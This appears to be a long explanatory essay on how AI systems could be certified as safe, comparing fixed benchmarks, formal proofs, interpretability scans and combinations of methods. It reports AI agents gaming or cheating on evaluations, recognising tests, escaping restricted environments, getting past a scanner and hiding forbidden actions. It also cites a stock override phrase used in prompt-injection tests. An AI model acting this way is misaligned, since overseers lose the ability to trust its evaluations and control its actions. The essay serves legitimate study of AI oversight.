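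The AI body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that independent members should form the majority. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need to hire highly paid staff and buy a lot of computing power. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security tests.

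The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and count any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model. Developers would submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first, but once the body had shown that its assessments were effective, developers would have to pass them before deploying a frontier model in the US. Hassabis suggests updating the evaluations perhaps every quarter to begin with, and replacing benchmarks that have become too easy. Developers would help write the tests at first, but he wants the body eventually to create its own secret tests so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

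If benchmark scores determine which models need testing, a developer could avoid the review by making a model score just below the threshold. Hassabis expects the prestige of the frontier label to discourage this. Prestige may be enough while the review is voluntary, but it will probably matter less once a failed review can block a release.

Hassabis is firmly committed to one standard and one body, but much less to one method. The assessments he describes include tests for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, tests for deception or attempts to bypass safeguards, and checks on good practice, such as whether a model writes out its reasoning legibly. He would like third-party auditors to help. Most of this is behavioural evaluation. He doesn't ask for formal verification or a study of the model's internal activity, though his plan leaves room for both. The test also wouldn't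 stay fixed for long. Every developer would face the same protocol in any one quarter, which would prevent them from shopping around for an easier one, but models that passed in spring and autumn might have taken quite different tests.

Much of the criticism concerned independence. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) compares industry funding to sellers paying for bond ratings. It proposes letting AI companies pay for shared testing tools, which would keep results comparable between evaluators, but not letting their money influence the definition of "safe". *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes complaints about FINRA. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", FINRA labelled none, although an economic consultancy identified at least 13 that seemed to qualify. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objected to the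 system starting as voluntary and asked for a precise plan to make it mandatory.

Other critics asked who would have the final say. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release from its first day. The Cato Institute points out that self-regulation in American finance left gaps, and that Congress responded by expanding the SEC's authority in 1975. Thomas supports a FINRA-style body and proposed one in April, but he notes that none of the proposals covers who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer disputed a result. He would fund the body by charging companies that provide computing power, so that it depends less on any single developer.

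Nguyen and colleagues also argue that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, and that a certificate based on one test at one moment fails for systems that keep changing. They would certify developers' processes and continuous monitoring instead. This would suit an email agent whose underlying model changes every few months, but a company choosing between two agents would no longer have a single score for comparing them.

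The Trump administration circulated a draft order to create such a body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the effort had lost momentum. On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to establish safety standards and to let third-party auditors check their internal controls, but the accord has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that the companies have since promised to hire the auditors by the end of the year. Auditing a company's controls is closer to what Nguyen and colleagues recommend than to a common test for every model.

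### When the test becomes the target

The main objection to a fixed test is that developers will work towards the test rather than towards safety. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. A test score is informative because the things that make a system safe usually also raise its score. When a certificate depends on the score, developers look for easy ways to raise it, and some of those do nothing for safety. If every attack in the email agent's test contains the phrase "ignore your previous instructions", the developer can train the agent to reject any message with that phrase. The agent will pass the test but still obey an attacker who words the command differently.

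This happened with bond ratings too. The agencies let banks use the software that rated pools of debt, so banks could adjust a pool until it barely qualified for the top rating. If the software underestimated some risk, banks had a reason to fill their pools with it. Because the method was fixed and public, banks could tell in advance what rating a pool would get, which made the method's mistakes easier to exploit.

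The diesel emissions scandal is the best-documented example. European regulators used to measure a new car's exhaust only in a laboratory. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a set pattern of speeds called the New European Driving Cycle, which took just under 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres. American regulators used different patterns in the same way. The cycles were public, and laboratories could repeat them and compare results, so the tests had most of the advantages that supporters of fixed tests want.

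Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. Removing these gases can use extra fuel or a special fluid that drivers have to refill. Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the US without accepting all the drawbacks of meeting its strict limits, so its engineers installed software that recognised the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in September 2015 that the software monitored the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, the air pressure and the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is tested on rollers. *How They Did It* (Moritz Contag and colleagues, 2017) found that the software also compared the distance driven with stored curves that matched the official test cycles. The emission controls worked fully if the car seemed to be in a test. On the road the software weakened them, and the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted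 amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had put such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

Official testing missed this for years. In 2014 researchers from West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, although both had met it in a Californian laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road. American regulators investigated and made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's next diesel models without an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted what it had done.

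In September 2017, the European Union began applying a road test with binding limits to new car models. Officials had been working on it since 2011 because they suspected that cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. A tester attaches portable equipment to the car and drives for 90 to 120 minutes through towns, countryside and motorways. The laboratory test continues alongside it. Regulators had to allow a margin on the road test because traffic and weather vary and the portable equipment is less accurate. At first, a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly to give manufacturers time to adapt. The figure later fell to 1.43 and then, for newer models, to 1.1. The road test was therefore much less exact than the laboratory test initially, but regulators could tighten it as the equipment improved.

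A fixed test can lose its value even if no one commits fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation found that the gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions of new European cars grew from about 9% in 2001 to 42% in 2015. Manufacturers used legal tolerances in the test procedure and adopted technologies that saved more fuel in the laboratory than on the road. The official figures improved every year, but drivers got only part of the benefit.

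### Agents that try to work out the scoring

Volkswagen's engineers decided to deceive the regulators, but AI agents may look for ways around a test without anyone telling them to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, more than to steal the answers. The test measured hacking ability, so the agents were not trying to appear safe. But the same behaviour in a safety test could lead to false acceptance, because an agent that knows how the certifier scores it may satisfy the scoring rule without being safe.

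The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found less dramatic cheating in its own tests of hacking ability. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI examined for cheating attempted it at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the test software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. NIST has also documented agents that solved tasks with information they were not supposed to have. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and they warn that these checks cause delays and that cheating can invalidate an evaluation entirely. This weakens the argument that fixed tests are cheap, because even if running the tasks may take only an afternoon, the certifier may also have to pay someone to find out how the agent got its score.

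In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of how often agents exploit loopholes instead of doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, the lowest of any model, and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low rates show that a capable model doesn't have to cheat often. But Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. At 0.8% per opportunity, an agent with 100 independent opportunities would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

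The tracker shows the value of a common test, since nobody could have made these comparisons from the developers' separate reports. It also shows how much a certifier's choice of test matters. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on the tracker's test of hidden commands, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, while another Google model had one of the highest rates of cheating. The company buying an email agent would want to know about both. Now that the tracker is public, developers have a reason to train their models on similar scenarios, so a low rate next year may be weaker evidence than a low rate today.

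### Secret questions, rotation, revision and audits

Supporters of fixed tests can respond to gaming in several ways, though each makes the results harder to compare or repeat. One is to keep the questions secret, as Hassabis eventually wants to do. Every system can still face the same questions, so comparisons remain fair. But outsiders can't repeat the test, and a developer whose model fails can't easily challenge the result. The questions also become less secret with use, because testing a model on its developer's servers sends them through the developer's computers.

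Secret questions work best against memorised answers and may do less against other kinds of cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems on which they could easily cheat, for example by editing the files that checked their work. Adding hidden test cases barely improved detection of cheating, while a language model judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases.

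A certifier can also draw a new set of questions from a large collection for each applicant. This makes memorisation less useful, but it also makes scores depend more on luck. Suppose one email agent resists 98% of the attacks in the collection and another resists 96%, and each faces its own random selection of 100. The worse agent will get the higher score about one time in seven. With 10,000 attacks each, this would almost never happen, but writing that many attacks would take far more work. Exam boards reduce the problem by including some of the same questions in every edition and using them to adjust for difficulty, but those shared questions then become the most valuable ones to leak.

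Frequent revision gives developers less time to tune their systems to the test, but it also removes much of the benefit of a target known in advance, and small developers have to pay for each round of changes. Scores from different editions are not directly comparable. The certifier can run the old and new editions on the same models and work out a conversion between the scores, but the conversion may be wrong for a new model that works differently from those models.

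Random audits check systems that are already in use. With the company's permission, an assessor could send hidden commands to the email agent's real inbox without warning the developer. Each company has different tools and messages, so the results would be a poor basis for ranking agents, but they would show whether an agent performs about as well at work as it did in the certification test. Audits can also deter developers from gaming the test if the penalties are large enough. If a developer expects to gain $10 million by gaming the test and has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to make honesty more profitable. Kahn cites a former head of enforcement at FINRA who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

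How well any of these measures works depends on what the system recognises. An unannounced pattern of speeds would probably have exposed Volkswagen's software, which relied partly on stored curves to recognise the test. The EPA told manufacturers in September 2015 that it would add unpredictable tests. But software that reacted only to a motionless steering wheel would have passed any pattern driven on rollers. A language model that can recognise artificial situations in general poses this problem, so new questions in the same artificial setting may not reveal how it behaves in real use.

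## The case for one decisive method: mathematical proof or a full account of the model's internals

Secret questions, rotation and audits all make a test harder to game, but a developer or a model may still manage it. Some researchers conclude that certifiers should stop collecting weak evidence and put their effort into one method that could settle whether a system is safe. The two serious candidates are a mathematical proof of safety and an account of the model's internals complete enough to show how it will behave.

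### Why more tests may not be enough

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Checking individual cases can never establish that a formula works for every whole number, so mathematicians need a proof. People who want a decisive method see AI safety in much the same way. An email agent can receive far more possible messages than anyone could test, and an attacker needs only one that works.

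Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the fullest version of this argument in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. Someone could also plant a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes a model misbehave, and use cryptography to make it extremely hard to find. Dalrymple and his colleagues rank ways of verifying a system from 0 to 10, with a standardised set of tests at 2 and a form of automated red-teaming at 4. They think strong guarantees start at 8.

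Proponents of a single decisive method cite bridge-building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Engineers later developed a deeper theory of structures, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for investing in theory but a weaker one for relying on it alone, since engineers still test steel and inspect bridges. They also know what a bridge has to do much better than anyone knows what a general-purpose AI model must never do.

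Weak evidence can sometimes add up, as it did with Perrin's many estimates of the number of molecules. It is less likely to do so when all the weak methods observe behaviour and the model behaves well whenever it detects an observer.

### A guarantee in three parts

Dalrymple and his colleagues call their approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification, given the world model, and produces either a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

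The company with the email agent could use this approach to enforce a rule that no more than 100 customer records leave the company in a day. It puts a small program, the gate, between the agent and the mail server. The gate keeps a counter c, which it resets to zero at midnight. When the agent asks to send a message containing k records, the gate checks whether c + k is 100 or less. If it is, the gate sends the message and adds k to c. Otherwise it blocks the message.

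Let s be the number of records that have actually left since midnight. The specification is that s never exceeds 100. To prove it, the verifier shows that s = c and c ≤ 100 at all times:

- At midnight both s and c are zero, so the statement is true.
- If the statement is true before a request and the gate blocks the message, neither number changes, so it is still true.
- If the gate sends the message, both numbers rise by k, and the gate has just checked that the new total is at most 100. The statement is true again.

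By induction, the statement holds after any number of requests. The proof does not depend on the language model, so it would still hold if the company switched to next year's more capable version.

The world model in this example assumes that mail can leave only through the gate, that the gate counts records correctly, that nothing else can change the counter, and that the gate handles requests one at a time. The last assumption is easy to overlook. If it is false and two requests for 40 records arrive together when the counter is at 60, the gate may check both against 60, approve both and let the day's total reach 140. The proof would contain no mistake, but it would not apply to the gate the company is running.

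Dalrymple and his colleagues list other properties that look provable fairly soon, such as that no one can log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) cites HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, whose formally verified software components have already withstood sustained red-teaming on real systems, including a manned helicopter. These components included seL4, the small core of an operating system.

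### Where the guarantee stops

A proof covers only the specification and the world model, and either can be wrong. Attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through the hardware. In one such attack, Rowhammer, a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits in a neighbouring row change. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents does not protect against this.

Dalrymple and colleagues show how to account for such doubts in a guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose each email counts as a step and ε is one in 10,000. The formula guarantees about 90% for 1,000 emails but only 37% for 10,000. The true figures may be much better, because an error in the world model doesn't always lead to harm. But to guarantee 99.9% over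 10,000 emails, the company would need an ε of about one in ten million. The proof can't establish that ε. Someone has to estimate it by observing real mail systems, so the certifier still depends on the kind of evidence the proof was supposed to replace.

Some critics think the world is too complex for an adequate world model to exist. Dalrymple and his colleagues reply that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument seems incomplete, because the AI might have a good model that the certifier lacks, and an agent can cause a lot of damage by accident. They also argue, more convincingly, that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage over a test score, although someone still has to check the assumptions by other means.

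The specification is probably the bigger problem. The rule "no more than 100 records a day" is precise, but it is not quite what the company cares about. The agent could obey it and still send 100 records to a criminal every day. It could also describe a customer's medical history in its own words, and the gate might not recognise the description as a record. A tighter rule could fix these two cases, but the company would have to think of them first.

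General-purpose systems make this much harder. Dalrymple and his colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer can substitute something easier to measure, but a system that optimises strongly for the substitute may satisfy it in harmful ways, which is Goodhart's problem again. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but an assessor would then need a reliable way to read the model's beliefs to verify this.

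Sometimes it helps to define safety for the whole system. Nobody can write an exact definition of a picture of a pedestrian, but engineers can define what it means for a car not to hit a pedestrian. This works for collisions because people broadly agree on what counts as one, but it works less well for manipulation, bad advice or misuse of personal information.

### What AI-written proofs change

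The traditional objection to formal verification was its cost, because specialists had to write the proofs and the work grew rapidly with the size of the system. That objection is now much weaker, because in 2026 AI systems produced machine-checked proofs that settled several famous problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A certifier doesn't have to trust the AI that found a proof, because a separate program of a few hundred lines can check every step. The company might soon be able to afford a proof about its whole mail server as well as the gate.

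However, mathematicians had already stated those famous problems precisely, in some cases decades earlier, so the AI didn't have to decide what was worth proving. No one has stated as precisely what it means for an AI system to be harmless, and a proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong specification. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them as the search for proofs scales up, and she wants people to audit these most carefully.

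AI can help with that too. It could suggest specifications, criticise them, or find cases where two candidates give different results. For the email agent, it might point out that 100 records a day adds up to 36,500 a year. The company would still have to decide whether that was acceptable, and its customers might disagree with the decision.

Most of these examples concern ordinary code, and proving things about a neural network is harder. Ammann says it may be infeasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. A promising alternative is to train another network to find a certificate, such as a quantity resembling energy that falls at every step until the grid settles. Finding such a quantity is difficult, but checking it is much easier. The method requires a definition of stability that engineers can supply, whereas there is no agreed quantity of this kind for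 honesty.

The main British programme in this area is *Safeguarded AI*, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) with a budget of £59 million. David Dalrymple, first author on the guaranteed safe AI paper, launched it to demonstrate AI in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper".

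In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He had planned to fund a team to develop the AI skills the programme needed, but now thought ordinary models would soon acquire many of them anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into its tools for modelling and verification. It also dropped a planned funding round for industrial applications and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who has since become director, writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

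The programme runs until the end of 2027. Its most recent funding call, open until July 2026, had one track for teams that build and verify security-critical components and another for adversarial evaluation. ARIA changed course because AI advanced quickly, not because the mathematics failed, and better-protected software would be valuable in itself. But the programme's first target is now the security of computer systems, and verifying a component such as a firewall doesn't prove that a general-purpose model is safe.

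### A brain scan for AI models

The other candidate is to examine the model directly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known case for this in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He argues that developers grow AI models more than they build them, so even the developers don't know why a model makes a particular choice. Behaviour is a poor guide to whether a model is deceptive, because a deceptive model behaves misleadingly. Amodei compares relying on behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

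Amodei wants something like an MRI scan for AI models. Assessors would examine a finished model and have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei was also willing to bet strongly that within five to ten years it would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI.

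His optimism came from recent progress. Language models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so most single neurons respond to several unrelated things. To separate these, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activations. It rewrites each list of activations as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. Many of the entries, called features, correspond to something a person can recognise, such as music that expresses discontent. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature and see how the model's answers change.

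Anthropic then began to trace how features affect one another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps produce the answer "Austin". In another experiment, one team gave a model a hidden flaw and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

The gaps were large even by Amodei's own account. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the researchers had found about 3% at most. He also thought it was too early to make such scans compulsory, because it was not clear what a law should require of companies.

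He also warned that the scan is valuable because developers have not trained the model to pass it. If they train directly on what the scan shows, the model may learn to look healthy when it isn't. Even repeatedly using the scan to guide changes to training slowly weakens it. If a certifier relied on the scan alone, every developer would have a strong reason to train models to pass it, so a decisive internal test could fail in the same way as a fixed behavioural test.

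### The difficulty of proving a negative

Amodei proposed using the scan alongside other safety techniques, not certifying a model on a scan alone. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used to think that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In 2025 he argued, in a personal capacity, that it probably won't provide them for AI systems much more intelligent than people. He suggested that "highly reliable" might mean roughly a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

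Nanda accepted that a deceptive model's internal activity may be harder to disguise than its answers. But he thought people were demanding more rigour from behavioural tests than from interpretability. Interpretability tools make errors and miss things, and researchers don't know what is really happening in the network, so they can't fully check the results. Models also seem to contain many uncommon, odd or partly learned rules alongside the neater mechanisms that researchers can describe. A sufficiently capable model might even learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

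Nanda's most important point for a certifier is that failing to find a mechanism for deception doesn't show that there is none, because the tools may have missed it. Finding one and showing that it affects the model's behaviour is good evidence of a problem, but a safety certificate depends mainly on finding nothing. Nanda also doubted that anyone could say whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough.

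One possible answer is to build a reduced model from only the parts that researchers understand and use it in place of the original, leaving any hidden deception behind. This would be an excellent solution if researchers understood 99.9% of a model and the reduced version still worked. Sceptics reply that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts they try to explain. Many small mechanisms that look harmless separately might also do something unexpected together.

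Nanda thought behavioural tests would also fall short of high reliability, so he didn't favour relying on them alone. He preferred a portfolio of imperfect safeguards in which interpretability helps catch some problems that other methods miss. He was unsure about the long run, since large numbers of AI researchers might make discoveries he could not foresee.

Developers put a lot of effort into training a model's answers to sound friendly and honest, but they seldom train its internal activity to look that way. The internal activity may therefore be a better guide than the answers, at least until developers start to optimise it too. This is a good reason to require some interpretability evidence, but it doesn't show that such evidence would be enough on its own.

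Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, as Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team now chooses specific safety problems to solve and measures its progress empirically.

### How reliable interpretability is now

The tools have improved since Amodei and Nanda wrote. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate activations into ordinary English. One language model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two models together, so the first learns to write descriptions that preserve the information needed for the reconstruction.

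Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. It refused and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning that the situation might be a test. But its translated activations included the thought that the scenario seemed designed to manipulate it. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the method detected that the model recognized a test more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model almost never said so in most of them.

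An assessor who read only the model's answers would have missed this, which supports Amodei's view of what interpretability can offer. But the translations are not a literal record of the model's thoughts, because the training rewards descriptions for letting the second model rebuild the activation, not directly for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues backed up their audit findings with independent methods, which a certifier using the tool alone could not do.

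*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that interpretability can count as a form of evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. An assessor might claim, for example, that a particular internal pattern makes the email agent obey commands hidden in messages. The claim is falsifiable if the assessor states in advance that suppressing the pattern will stop the hijacking. It is reproducible if the explanation still holds when someone repeats the analysis or moves to different kinds of message. It is predictive if the assessor can use it to identify which new emails will hijack the agent before anyone sends them.

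Existing methods can meet some of these demands in narrow settings. One medical model assessed arthritis from knee X-rays by first identifying features that doctors had defined. When doctors corrected features it had got wrong, its assessments improved significantly. But this depended on experts having already chosen and labelled the right features, and nobody has a comparable list for everything an email agent might do.

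Other findings have not carried over to new data. Researchers studying a model's activity in chats found a feature associated with refusing requests, but it did not generalise to ordinary text from the web. This is partly because several explanations can fit the same data. If every doctor in the data is a man, a neuron that activates for doctors may be responding to their profession or their sex, and researchers can only tell which by testing examples that separate the two. Lee, Liu and colleagues conclude that many current claims about mechanisms fall short of falsifiable explanations.

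Results can also depend on who does the analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines circuits, the groups of connected components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. To find a circuit, an analyst has to make several choices, such as how to measure a component's importance, and more than one option is often defensible. The paper reports a flip rate of about 0.73 for conclusions when these choices vary. The choice of metric matters most, but standardising it removes only about 0.14 of the total, so a regulator could not solve the problem by prescribing one metric. It could, however, require assessors to repeat their analysis with different reasonable choices and report how often the conclusion changes.

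Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey, published in November, on whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They think interpretability research offers a path towards evaluating and controlling AI, but say it is not clear that current approaches are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They treat this research as one methodology among many, and list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among its risks. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the paper on guaranteed safe AI, was a senior adviser on the survey.

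Anthropic's interpretability team has substantially changed its priorities over the past year. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explained that the team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now focuses more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, which the team still needs to improve, evaluate, and deploy.

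The team is still interested in what happens inside models, and it changed its approach partly because interpretability has become more urgent. Assessors often look for problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also wants to investigate why models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. An incomplete tool can be very useful in such an investigation because the investigators already know that something went wrong, whereas a certifier usually has to decide without that knowledge.

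### What would justify relying on one method

A proof could almost support a certificate on its own if the claim were narrow enough. For the limit of 100 records, the certifier would need to confirm that the proof describes the software the company runs and that its assumptions about the mail system are true. Engineers could check for other routes out of the network and make the gate process one request at a time. This work is manageable, though they would have to repeat the checks after any relevant change.

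To certify a general-purpose agent by proof alone, the developer would also need a specification that covers the harms people care about. Independent experts could test a proposed specification by looking for harmful behaviour that it permits. If they kept finding examples, the certifier should reject the specification, however good the proof was. If they found none after a long search, that would be encouraging, but they might have missed something, as a red team might. The certifier would also need evidence that errors in the world model were rare enough for the number of actions the agent would take.

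Assessors would need to measure how often an internal scan misses problems. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is deceptive, and the scan catches 90% of deceptive agents without ever raising a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of deception is still about 1.1%. To bring it down to 0.1%, the scan would have to catch about 99.1% of deceptive agents. To establish such a rate, researchers would need to test the scan on hundreds of models they knew to be deceptive. They can create those models by planting deception during training, but deception that arises unintentionally may look different inside the network.

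The scan would also have to produce the same result when different assessors used it, and keep working on new kinds of model. Developers would have to be prevented from training their models to pass it, perhaps by keeping some of the tools secret. If the certificate was meant to cover ordinary mistakes as well as deception, the scan would have to detect both.

A full account of the model's internals could eventually be combined with mathematical proof. Dalrymple and his colleagues suggest using interpretability tools to extract the procedure a network has learned, rewriting it as ordinary code, and proving that the code meets a specification. Researchers have extracted such procedures from small networks that learned simple algorithms. If they could do the same for the model inside an email agent, the certifier would no longer have to guess what undetected behavior the network might have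 learned, but someone would still have to write the specification.

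## The case for several complementary methods

Until a proof or an internal scan can meet those conditions for a general-purpose agent, certifiers have to work with methods that each miss something. The third position in the debate is that certifiers should use several methods, chosen so that one catches what another misses. Nanda's portfolio of imperfect safeguards is one version of this position.

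### What a second method adds

The case for several methods assumes that assessors who use different methods observe different things about a system and rely on different assumptions to draw conclusions about its safety from what they observe. If so, one method may reveal a fault that another misses, and when a false assumption invalidates one argument for safety, another may still hold.

Suppose an assessor tries three methods on ten versions of the email agent, each with a different known fault. A fixed test finds seven of the faults. A second test finds six, all among the same seven. An internal scan finds only three, but they are the three that the fixed test missed. The second test finds twice as many faults as the scan but adds nothing to the fixed test, while the scan brings the total to ten. A certifier choosing a second method therefore needs to know how many faults it finds that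 the first one misses, which its overall success rate doesn't show.

More methods are not always better. Two benchmarks built from the same list of attacks are nearly the same method, and if none of the certifier's methods can detect a fault, using all of them won't help.

The table covers three of the methods introduced earlier and adds evidence from use, which means logs, incident reports and monitoring data from a system's real work. A certifier can collect some of this evidence before full release by allowing a limited trial.

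| Method | What assessors observe | Typical blind spot | Method most likely to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluation | Outputs on chosen tasks under fixed conditions | Inputs outside the test; a model that behaves well because it recognises the test | Red-teaming for new inputs; interpretability for recognition of the test |
| Red-teaming | Outputs under attacks that change in response to the system | Ordinary mistakes, and harm that builds up slowly without an attacker | Evidence from use |
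| Interpretability | Activity inside the model | Mechanisms the tools can't read; whether a pattern leads to harmful actions | Behavioural evaluation, including red-teaming |
| Evidence from use | What the system does in real work | Rare disasters, attacks no one has tried yet, and anything the logs leave out | Red-teaming |

For the email agent, a fixed test shows how often it obeys familiar hidden commands, and a red team may find new wordings that it obeys more often. Neither is likely to reveal that the agent tends to leave emails in Portuguese out of its summaries, because no attacker is involved and nobody thought to test it. A few weeks of real use would probably reveal the problem. But a first month without attacks reveals little about what will happen when a skilled attacker targets the company.

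In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reported that once its staff were using a new model internally, the model did things that had not appeared in earlier evaluations. It broke out of restricted environments, got past a scanner, and carried out sequences of actions that looked harmless individually but suspicious together.

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers and government safety institutes, assessed these kinds of evidence in a document on research priorities from a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They said that capability evaluations were almost universal but varied widely in rigour, and that it remained difficult to predict worst-case risks from laboratory results. A system may behave worse than the worst behaviour assessors find, so evaluations tend to underestimate the danger. In one of their examples, from April 2025, OpenAI failed to notice before release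 that its model GPT-4o had become so eager to please that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour.

They were more positive about red-teaming, which they called effective at finding vulnerabilities. Participants in one large competition found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products. But red teams sometimes miss weaknesses, especially when many agents interact. Studies of a system's effects on society provide the most direct evidence of harm, although the harm is often diffuse. Researchers who analysed posts on a ChatGPT forum saw a sharp rise in talk of emotional dependence nearly six months before major outlets reported the problem.

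The Singapore group thought interpretability offered unique ways to detect deception, but was unsure how much practical value it added to simpler methods. This doubt matters a lot to the case for several methods, because interpretability is the only method in the table that doesn't depend on what the system does. The group favoured "defence in depth", in which later safeguards catch what earlier ones miss. But it was setting research priorities, and did not say how many methods a certifier should require.

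### A safety case based on one kind of evidence

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that it was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with its developer's intentions. Because they claimed inability, they didn't have to prove that the model's aims were good. Their argument had two steps:

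1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing relevant facts about itself and its deployment and being able to use them.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Five stealth tests and eleven tests of situational awareness supported the second step. In one stealth test the model had to hide the evidence after doing something it shouldn't, and in another it had to get forbidden content past an automated monitor. It did poorly on both. Using both kinds of test seems to give some protection against error, since the conclusion would still hold despite a mistake about stealth if the model really lacked situational awareness.

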